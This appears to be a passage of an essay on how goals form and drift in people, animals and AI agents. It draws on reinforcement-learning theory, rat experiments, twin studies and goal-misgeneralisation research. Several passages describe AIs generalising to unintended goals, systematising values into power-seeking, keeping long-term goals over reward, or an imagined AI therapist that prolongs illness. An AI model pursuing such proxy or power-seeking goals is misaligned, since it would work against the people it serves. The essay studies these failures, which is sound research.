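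Say the student must decide whether to give up a career in law for ten years of musical training. On a scale where law is worth 5 to her and failing at music is worth 2, and with a 60% chance that the training makes her a devoted musician, she should choose music if

0.6 × u(musician) + 0.4 × 2 > 5

which means that u(musician) must be above 7. She can learn the 60% from the school's records, but Paul would deny that she can work out u(musician). She doesn't know what it is like to hear music as a trained player does, and the training would also change the preferences by which she judged the result. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

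Callard rejects the assumption that a single decision brings about the change. The student can take one class, then another, and each time she hears a little more and can judge a little better whether to go on. This is a good reply where the steps are small and she can turn back, but it doesn't help with having a child. Even in the gradual case, the earlier steps have already changed the person who judges the next one, so she might approve every step and still arrive at a life she would have rejected at the start.

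Paul's argument is about whether such a choice can be rational by the chooser's present standards. People can still acquire new values on this view, but the justification they can have in advance is limited. The argument doesn't address what causes the change.

### From habits to explicit goals

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, described in *Value Formation* (2022) how an artificial agent might reason its way from habits to explicit goals. The agent starts with many habits, each of which prompts an action in response to some part of the agent's model of the world. Evolution, gradient descent or the brain's reward system has built these habits through small improvements, and together they get a fair amount of the available reward. When the environment becomes too complex for fixed habits, the same process gives the agent a general planner. The planner takes the agent's world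 model and target values for things in it, and outputs the actions that would bring those things closest to their targets.

The planner needs a source of targets. Reward may not be able to provide them, because the agent may have no concept of what produces it, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. The habits also contain know-how that the world-model lacks. An agent that planned without them would lose that know-how, and a process that only makes small improvements would not produce such a loss. Ruthenis therefore expects the habits to direct the planner at first. In people, pain can determine which problem they think about, fear can keep them from considering certain plans, and a reflex can override the plan they chose.

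The agent then begins to interpret its habits. It notes when each one activates and imagines situations to see how it would respond. In the comments below the post, Ruthenis gives the example of someone in a forest at night who hears a crunching noise and is suddenly on guard. She reflects and works out that this reaction protects her from ambush. She can then plan directly to avoid ambush, for instance by not camping beside a waterfall that would drown out footsteps, which the reflex alone could never have led her to do.

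In the last stage, which Ruthenis calls value compilation, the agent looks for a broader goal behind several narrow ones. For example, a vain man who grew up rich likes expensive cars and silk pillows. He concludes that he really values high status, and would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. If two goals conflict and no broader goal covers both, the agent weighs them by how strongly each habit responds. If one goal loses completely, the agent may break it down into the purposes it served. A smoker who cares more about health might find that smoking relaxed him and made him feel cool, and look for something else that does both.

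The order of these steps can affect the result. Suppose a woman likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them and fears being near them, and the three feelings are equally strong. In a country with few spiders, she combines the two likings into the thought that she likes spiders. When she moves somewhere with many, she may decide that she likes them only at a distance, or she may suppress the fear. If she had considered all three feelings together, she might have concluded that spiders are fairly interesting but too frightening. Adding up the strengths of her feelings can't explain the difference, because the total is the same in any order. The order matters because "I like spiders" is broader than the likings it replaced, and she has already committed herself to it when the fear appears.

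Ruthenis's interpretation stage is a case of discovery, and weighing conflicting goals makes them consistent. The vain man's past habits don't establish his conclusion that he values status, because cars and silk pillows fit both a love of comfort and a love of status. A choice between a hard antique throne and a soft, cheap sofa would distinguish the two, but he never faced such a choice in childhood. When he settles on status, he gives up comforts that he would have kept under the other interpretation. His reasoning has added something to his goals, even though he believes he has only uncovered them.

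The new goal may also last. Ruthenis suggests that in people it attracts the reinforcement the old likings used to get, so the old likings may die out. But if an AI's weights no longer change, its original habits stay in place, and it can recompile them when it finds a mistake.

### Does consistency require a single goal?

The first long comment on *Value Formation* praises the post but disputes several of its steps. The commenter doubts that habits would ever lose control to the planner, and thinks the planner might remain a tool of the habits. The commenter also finds it implausible that a planner would treat quieting the habits as an end in itself, and objects to arguing from what a selection process would favour without showing how training would produce that result.

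The most important objection is to the claim that efficient agents tend towards a single goal. Ruthenis argues that an agent with scattered goals would act against itself and be open to exploitation, but allows that the process may end with several goals. The commenter correctly replies that a utility function can set the terms on which an agent trades ice cream against diamonds. An agent that always values one diamond as much as fifty ice creams has two ultimate goals and consistent preferences. The need for consistency therefore gives an agent a reason to settle its rates of exchange, but no reason to replace what it values.

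Ruthenis makes a better argument based on unfamiliar situations. Someone who has learned only the manners of one society won't know how to behave in another, while someone who has worked out that manners exist to make people comfortable can learn the new ones quickly. In the discussion, Ruthenis accepts that training in a single society would produce only the local manners, and expects the habit of looking for a broader goal to develop in agents that training keeps moving between societies. Researchers could test this by varying how diverse the training is.

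A second commenter raised the stability argument about the pianist and the golf pill again, asking why an agent that plans for its present goals wouldn't block any reasoning that threatened to discard them. Ruthenis agreed that some people do block it, such as those who distrust abstract arguments for the greater good and refuse to give up a moral rule. An AI that reasons about its goals might therefore stop at any point, depending on how strongly its habits resist.

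*Value systematization*, an essay on a closely related process, treats this resistance as one side of a trade-off. It defines systematisation as learning to represent old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. How far an agent goes in this direction depends on how much it cares about simplicity relative to keeping its existing values, which the essay calls conservatism. Utilitarians have gone unusually far, since they reduce most moral concerns to welfare and accept the odd conclusions that follow, but hardly anyone feels a need to systematise their taste in food. The essay predicts that early human-level AIs will be more conservative than people, because brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more.

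Broader goals aren't necessarily better ones. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might come to see them all as cases of gaining power. One that values obedience and human morality might settle on doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Goals can also become narrower. If developers train an AI that wants resources in settings where money is the only resource, it may end up wanting just money.

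The essay describes two possible causes of such changes. Gradient descent might simplify the values without the model thinking about them. Or the model might consider which new values would best cover its old ones, and intend for training to build its conclusions into its weights. Only the second would be an AI counterpart of what the philosophers describe.

### Reflection as a cause of AI goals

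Mallen credits Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, with the point that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. In a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Habryka wrote that he expected reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. The post's appendix says reflection could matter because long chains of reasoning could build on one another as human culture does, and the resulting preferences might end up far from anything training favoured.

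Redwood Research gives two more specific reasons to think that an AI which wants reward, or something close to it, would not keep that goal on reflection. The first is that such an AI may also have some weak long-term goals, perhaps by accident. A long-term goal gives the AI a reason to make sure it still has that goal in ten years, whereas a desire for reward on the current task gives it little reason to preserve that desire. The long-term goals could therefore outlast the desire for reward. The second reason is that "reward" has no clear meaning in many situations. Wanting it would give little guidance to an AI that controlled its own reward process or was deciding what to do with distant stars. *Value systematization* makes a similar point about values tied to the training process, and predicts that AIs will move towards values that still apply after training.

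These are different kinds of change. If a long-term goal prevails because it gives the AI more reason to preserve it, the AI already had that goal and reflection only strengthened it, whether or not the AI saw anything good in it. Redwood Research also doubts that long-term goals would always have the advantage, since an AI with short-term aims or firm rules of conduct has its own reasons to control how its motives develop. The argument about unclear concepts comes closer to showing how an AI could acquire a new goal. An AI that finds "reward" undefined in its situation has to settle on a replacement, and its old goal may not determine which one.

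These are still forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 retracted its supposed secret goals, which shows that a model can reject a stated goal as it reasons. But someone else had written the opening words, so the model was not revising a goal of its own.

A better test would record which of two outcomes a model chooses across many tasks, let it reflect on its values, and then check whether it chooses differently on tasks it didn't mention while reflecting. A comparison group could reason for as long about something else. The researchers would also have to test the model in a new conversation, because a model with fixed weights loses its conclusions when a conversation ends unless shared memory or continued training preserves them. Redwood Research thinks they could be preserved in these ways.

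## Do acquired goals stay tied to the given ones?

The pianist practised for praise at seven, but at twenty-five she plays with nobody listening. Psychologists have long disagreed about how to explain this change. William McDougall held that only a few inborn instincts can motivate a person, so her playing would still have to serve one of them, whether or not she could say which. Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that a goal can start as a means to something inborn and then persist without it, which he called functional autonomy.

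In one of Allport's examples, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still craves the sea. In another, a man who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding money after he becomes rich. Allport grants that such goals came from earlier ones, but thinks the link is now purely historical, just as a tree grew from its seed but no longer feeds on it.

The examples show that the first motive has gone, but some other given goal may have replaced it. The banker may miss the excitement of sailing or the company of the crew, and people may be born wanting both. Allport also cites experiments on rats. Those that learned a habit while hungry often kept it up after eating their fill. In another experiment, a researcher twice coated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution that they tried to clean off. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation, but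 they still made many cleaning movements.

McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practised means turn into motives, he asked, why doesn't everyone develop a passion for walking or getting dressed? Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still acquiring it. A toddler does walk for the sake of walking, and interests such as art and science last because nobody ever finishes learning them. This answers McDougall but suggests a rival explanation, that people may be born wanting to get better at things. If so, the pianist's love of playing would still serve a given goal, though a different one from her wish for praise.

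### How a means comes to have value

Reinforcement learning offers a precise account of how a means becomes worth something to an agent. After each step, the agent adjusts V(s), its estimate of the future reward to expect from situation s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the same quantity PPO uses to assign credit to actions, where s′ is the next situation. The factor α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Because the rule uses the agent's own estimate of the next situation's value, a situation can gain value even if no reward directly follows it.

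Suppose the young pianist opens the piano, finishes a piece and then hears her mother's praise, which counts as a reward of 1. Nobody ever praises her for opening the piano. With α at ½, γ at 1 and both estimates starting at 0, her estimates change as follows:

| After evening | Value of the open piano | Value of a finished piece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
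| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On the second evening, for instance, the estimated value of the open piano rises by ½ × (0 + 0.50 − 0) = 0.25, only because a finished piece had gained value the evening before. Both estimates eventually approach 1.

If the praise then stops, the value of the finished piece falls to 0.50 after one evening, while the open piano's value stays at 1. Over the next two evenings, the open piano's value falls to 0.75 and then 0.50. It outlasts the praise for a while and then fades, unless the music or something else has begun to reward her.

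This is less than Allport wanted, since the value disappears once learning corrects the estimate. But under the same rule, a former means could keep its value indefinitely if learning stopped. Developers often freeze a network's weights when they deploy it, and unrewarded experience after that can't correct an estimate stored in those weights.

A single stored number also leaves out why a thing was valuable. If a rat learns while hungry that a lever is worth 1, it can't work out from that number what the lever is worth after a meal. Experimenters can therefore test how closely an acquired want follows a given need by changing the need and watching what the animal does before it can relearn.

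### Salt, thirst and the lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran such a test with 12 rats. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

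The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the signals of a severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never known, and the next day presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, but treated the other two levers much as before. Once their salt levels had recovered, the attraction partly reversed, although the rats had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

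An agent that relied on stored values would have started the day with a negative number for the salt lever, and could have raised it only by tasting salt and liking it. The rats must instead have remembered what the lever predicted, a salty taste, and valued that taste according to their present need. Robinson and Berridge use a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which puts the pull of a cue at

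r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is the value learned earlier and κ depends on the body's state. In the state the animal trained in, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned value stands. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1 and the shortage raises κ to about 7.4, whose natural logarithm is 2, the lever's pull becomes +1 (leaving out the last term). The formula describes the reversal without fully explaining it. The sugar lever became no more attractive, so κ must depend on what a cue predicts as well as on the state of the body.

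Experiments on what psychologists call incentive learning suggest the opposite. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) first let rats try a sweet drink, half of them while thirsty and half while not. They then trained the rats, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. After training, they let some of the rats have as much water as they liked and tested them when pressing the lever no longer produced the drink.

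When they were no longer thirsty, rats that had only ever had the drink while thirsty pressed about as much as in their last training session (107%). Rats that had tried it when they weren't thirsty pressed only 40% as much. Rats that lost their thirst therefore worked less for the drink only after they had learned from experience that it was worth less to them in that state. In a further experiment, each rat could earn one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. Once they had had plenty of water, the rats cut back more on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty, so they knew which action led to which drink.

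*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the apparent conflict, suggests that the key factor is how soon the outcome follows. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the salt came immediately afterwards. A rat working for a drink had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. The essay proposes that inborn circuits respond to bodily predictions, such as "salt is about to hit my tongue", and that the brain makes these only a few seconds ahead. Plans that reach further ahead depend on a general estimate of value trained by past experience. For example, rats that had trained while hungry and were now full kept pressing a lever for food but seldom opened the flap to get it.

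The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which both steps were actions. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson taught rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar water, or to do the two in the opposite order. They made half the rats ill right after drinking the sugar water and the other half six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had been made ill right away did the second action less than the other rats, but did the first just as much. In a second experiment, rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again after being ill. Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference between the two actions to cues, which they think directly influence whatever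 an animal does just before a reward.

Together, the experiments suggest that an acquired want follows a given need less closely when satisfaction is several steps away than when it is seconds away. This looser connection can look like autonomy. Allport's full rats, which kept up a habit they had learned while hungry, may never have found out what the food was worth to them when full. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that being less hungry did not detectably reduce rats' lever pressing unless they had eaten the pellets in that state before. The miser may be similar, if he learned what money was worth to him when he was poor and has spent too little since to find out what it is worth to him now.

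Very long training weakens the connection further. When researchers trained hungry rats extensively and then fed them, the rats pressed a little less, but whether they had previously eaten the pellets while full no longer made a difference, so what they had learned about the food's value no longer guided the action. This is closer to what Allport described, though an action that no longer depends on its outcome is better called a habit than a new ultimate goal. The pianist's playing is different from a habit in this sense, because the pianist would presumably stop if the piano made no sound.

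### What twins have in common

Given goals could also influence acquired ones through inheritance. Twin studies measure how much genes contribute to differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If growing up together makes both kinds of twins equally alike, then any extra resemblance between identical twins is due to genes, and the simplest estimate of the genetic share is

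h² = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

Correlations of 0.40 and 0.24, for example, give a heritability of 0.32. That matches the estimate for altruism in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024), which means genetic differences account for about a third of the variation in people's answers about altruism.

Results like this are common. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed every published twin study of human values and found that, in most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. *Values in Middle Childhood*, by Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, found a genetic contribution among 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. Upbringing matters more for some attitudes than for others. In the 2024 study, the environment that twins share accounted for 30% of the variation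 in authoritarianism (roughly, deference to authority and convention) but only 2% of the variation in wanting some social groups to rank above others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2025) similarly found that parents passed on authoritarianism partly through the environment they provided, but hardly passed on the preference for hierarchy that way.

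Critics cite these findings against shard theory, which they think understates the role of genes in moral, political and religious values. They also dispute its argument that a genome can't attach fear to a learned concept such as death. They say genes build spines and retinas without locating them first, because selection keeps the variants that work. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a retina forms in the same place in every embryo, whereas where a concept forms depends on learning.

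Defenders of shard theory reply that a value can be heritable even if every step in acquiring it was learned, because heritability concerns why people differ and leaves open how anyone's values develop. Genes might make sounds more rewarding for one child than for another, or make one child learn faster, and the two would then form different values from much the same experiences. The genome encodes nothing about Schubert, but identical twins who both inherit a keen ear are more likely to both come to love his music.

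The reply is sound, so twin studies can't show whether genes specify values or adjust rewards. The studies do count against any version of the theory in which differences in values come almost entirely from differences in experience. Shard theorists would also need to say which inborn differences lead to which values. Until they do, their account fits almost any pattern of inheritance.

The estimates are uncertain. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that culture passed from parent to child can produce the same family resemblances as genes, and that researchers may need data on adopted children to tell the two influences apart. Even a perfect estimate would show only where a value came from, not whether the pianist would keep playing if she lost the inborn response to sound that first drew her to music.

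### Machines that set their own goals

With artificial agents, researchers know exactly which drives the agent started with. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, tried to build a system that would develop goals without anyone specifying them. They treat a goal as a summary of what has been rewarding, and their method rewrites a reward as a distance:

r = −(h(c) − f(a))² + other terms

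Here h(c) is the goal the agent reads from its surroundings c, and f(a) is the effect of its action a. The other terms depend on the surroundings alone or on the action alone. If an object is at position 3 and the agent moves its hand to position 1, the distance term is −4, while moving the hand to position 3 makes it 0. The agent starts with only the rewards and has to work out h and f.

In one experiment, the reward came from visual saliency, a measure of how much something stands out. The system learned to pick out its own hand and to represent objects as things to reach for, and then learned to reach for them. Its designers had chosen to reward saliency but had not given it the goal of reaching. Rolf and Asada also prove that any reward function can be described as the pursuit of goals. Like the theorems about utility, this result doesn't favour some goals over others. Their theory also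 rules out functional autonomy by definition, because it treats a goal as only a description of a desire that the reward system already supplies.

Later systems choose among many goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that invent their own tasks. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "end". In these systems, a goal is a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description, such as a target position for a block, and R is a function that measures progress towards the goal. The agent generates a goal, attempts it and rewards itself according to R.

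Designers still have to make the agent generate goals and prefer some to others. They do this with an intrinsic motivation, a built-in reward for things like novelty, surprise, learning progress or achieving self-set goals. Suppose an agent prefers whichever goal it is improving at fastest. If its success rate has risen from 10% to 12% at stacking blocks and from 40% to 60% at opening drawers, it will practise with drawers. Once it opens drawers successfully every time, it can't improve at that goal, so it goes back to the blocks.

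Such an agent behaves much as Allport said people do. It pursues a skill without outside reward while still learning it, and loses interest after mastering it. But in the agent, a built-in drive explains the whole pattern, and every particular goal serves that drive. Allport's observation about unfinished skills is therefore compatible with the view he opposed, though people may not work the same way.

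### When a learned reward treats a means as an end

Designers can also turn a means into an end by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The assistant can't tell which is true from her choice alone.

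Reward is how good a state is in itself, while value also counts what the state is likely to lead to. Many systems learn a reward function from people's choices, on the assumption that people choose whatever is more rewarding. But people also choose with the future in mind, so the learned reward includes some value. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take the future fully into account, a standard method learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

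One might expect this to do little harm, since a reward for useful steps should encourage an agent to take them. Marklund and colleagues give a simple example in which it is disastrous. An agent moves between three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The means has a reward of −1, and from there the agent can either stay or move on.
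- The end has a large reward, M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. The best possible average is therefore

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.99 / 1.02 ≈ 0.97 per step

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns M/20, which is 5, to the means. Under this reward, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay at the means forever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible result.

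A much smaller error is enough. Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The means has a value of about 97 relative to the common state, because an agent there can collect the 100 on its next move instead of waiting. If β is 0.03, the learned reward for the means is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 ≈ 1.9. A full round appears to earn only about 1 per step, so the agent stays put. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens however small β is, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

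The example depends on the agent being able to reach the end only rarely but stay at the means indefinitely. Some real tasks have both features. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. One agent that had learned its reward from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. If its learned reward is high for each short spell without washing, it may keep arranging short spells and never cure anyone, because a cured patient stops coming.

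The grid-world agents had a milder version of the same problem when their thirst penalty was too large, though a smaller penalty helped them. Rewarding a means can therefore help an agent that has little time to learn, if the reward is the right size. Engineers also have a safer method, which rewards the agent for getting closer to the final goal and subtracts the same amount for moving away, so that going in circles adds no reward.

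Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only their three-state example, and they expect learned rewards in practice to be messier than a simple mixture of reward and value. It is an open question how often real tasks combine a rare end with a repeatable means. The example also assumes that the agent perfectly maximises its given reward, which trained agents may not do. Still, the example helps explain why some acquired ends do more harm than others. Allport's miser can save money every day, but occasions that would justify spending it come much less often. A cook who comes to enjoy chopping vegetables for its own sake loses very little, because dinner follows within the hour.

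## Does a correct reward settle which goal is learned?

An assistant that keeps cooking vegetables Alice doesn't enjoy has learned the wrong goal from a faulty reward, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct one. Two groups of researchers showed this in 2022. Their agents received the reward the designers intended and learned to earn nearly all of it, then skilfully pursued something else when their surroundings changed. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Unlike an agent that scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward, an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the same reward that trained it.

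### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels. The agents got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places in new levels, the agents generally ran past it to the end.

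An agent can also miss the coin because it plays badly, so the researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. They measured these failures on levels like those in training. In a goal failure, the agent reached the end but missed the coin. They measured these on levels where the coin had moved. They also trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal failures, and larger shares reduced them further.

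An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had even partly learned to want coins. The 3.63-point gap equals about 8% of the levels in which the crude policy missed the coin. Some or all of it may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, since an agent that survives longer runs into more coins.

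Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a better control in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They repeated the CoinRun experiment with an invisible coin, and their agent earned almost the same reward as with a visible one. Langosco and colleagues had found a slightly larger effect, as their agent missed visible coins a little less often than invisible ones. Both results support the claim that the agent learned to go right and was nearly indifferent to the coin. They also show that the success rate is a poor guide to the agent's goal without a baseline.

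"Go right" is only one description of what the agent learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the agent in this experiment ignored the coin and "navigated to its original location instead". Langosco and colleagues tested something close to this by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was not heading for the place where the coin used to be. But the system's critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. A single correct reward had therefore produced two different proxies in one system.

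### Further cases and a definition

In one case described by Shah and colleagues, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed the partner and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could see the reward it had just received and so had the information needed to notice the problem.

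Their language-model case involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten dialogues in which a computer works out an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. It behaved as though its task included asking at least one question.

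Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by a system's capabilities and behaviour, without requiring that anything inside the system represent a goal. It occurs when a system in a new situation is capable of achieving the intended goal but acts as if it had another goal that fits its behaviour in training. They count the system as capable if a new prompt or a little extra training would get it to achieve the intended goal.

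Showing that a model learned the wrong goal from a correct reward requires showing that the reward was correct, which can be hard outside a game. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although its developers had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. If so, the reward was incorrect, and the model learned what the raters taught it.

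### How much contrary evidence training needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how often training must contradict a proxy goal to rule it out. In their setup, a level does not distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the coin is at the end. A level distinguishes them by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true reward. They scale the total reward for each level to between 0 and 1.

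Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, and β the share of deployment levels that do. Training seldom finds the best policy, so suppose it may settle on any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. By Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than β × C.

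The proof considers a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. It loses nothing on levels that don't distinguish the goals and at most 1 on each of the others. Suppose that 1% of training levels distinguish the goals, training tolerates a shortfall of 2%, 90% of deployment levels distinguish the goals, and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of those. Then

training shortfall ≤ 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02

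deployment shortfall > 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

A policy that looks nearly perfect in training can lose almost half the reward available in deployment. When CoinRun's coin was always at the end, α was 0, and even a perfect training score could not rule out such a policy.

The theorem proves that this can happen, but not that it is likely. A policy that always pursues the true goal would also pass training, as would many that pursue a mixture of the two, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for any environment in which two goals call for the same behaviour during training, and it too concludes only that training may produce the wrong goal. It also cites a proof that an agent which stays capable when its environment changes must have learned how that environment works. That proof takes the agent's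 goal as given. A demanding environment can therefore force an agent to learn the facts without determining its goal.

### Training where regret is greatest

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mixture, so rare levels hardly affect the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose concentrating on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets. For each policy, an adversary picks the mixture of levels with the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy whose regret against this adversary is lowest. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best by this standard will fall short of the best achievable reward by at most ε in deployment, whatever share of deployment levels distinguish the goals.

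This works because a policy that can see which level it is on could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels. The policy that always pursued the proxy would no longer pass, because the adversary would show it only levels that distinguish the goals, where its regret is above 0.5.

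The guarantee holds only if the adversary can find or make such levels, the reward is still correct on them, and deployment contains no level outside the adversary's range. These are strong requirements. For example, a designer who never thought of moving the coin might build a training environment in which it can't move.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In two of them, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in a corner of the maze in one world and usually on a dish in the other. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and most training levels have many more chests than keys. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and chest worlds, but 1% was enough in the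 dish world. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Methods that selected levels with high regret usually did better. With a share of 1% in the corner world, all of them produced mice that went for the cheese. The most powerful version, which could edit levels and was given the best achievable score on each, produced the intended behaviour at every share above zero that the researchers tried. In practice, a training method has to estimate the best achievable score. One version used the highest score the agent had ever reached on the level. In the chest world, agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the method failed to select the levels the agent most needed to train on. Combined with level editing, this version did worse than ordinary training.

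### What decides between goals that fit

If several goals earn the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour proxy goals that rely on simple features or are achieved more often than the intended goal. One of their agents fits the second idea. It was correctly rewarded only for opening chests, but it learned to treat collecting keys as an end in itself. In training there were half as many keys as chests, so finding keys was the main difficulty. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

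What counts as simple depends on the learner. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if colour mattered more to it than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found another explanation. A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent that finds the yellow line through the green grid will treat a green line the same way, and won't detect a red line on a black background. The reverse is true for an agent that uses the red grid.

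When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered 100 such agents a red line and a green line, about equal numbers preferred each. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and its training levels. Which grid an agent relied on explained only about half of the variation in choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Seeds also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

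Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns across training histories. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then put most of them through a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, they let each agent choose between pairs of objects, many of them new to it. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, which the researchers attribute to the type of network they used. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, and an established preference made it harder for a new one to form.

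Their model of these results has a simple core. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object towards a target, and more salient features get more of the increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 5 and that shape gets four times as much of any increase as colour:

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of a cross |
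| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 4 |

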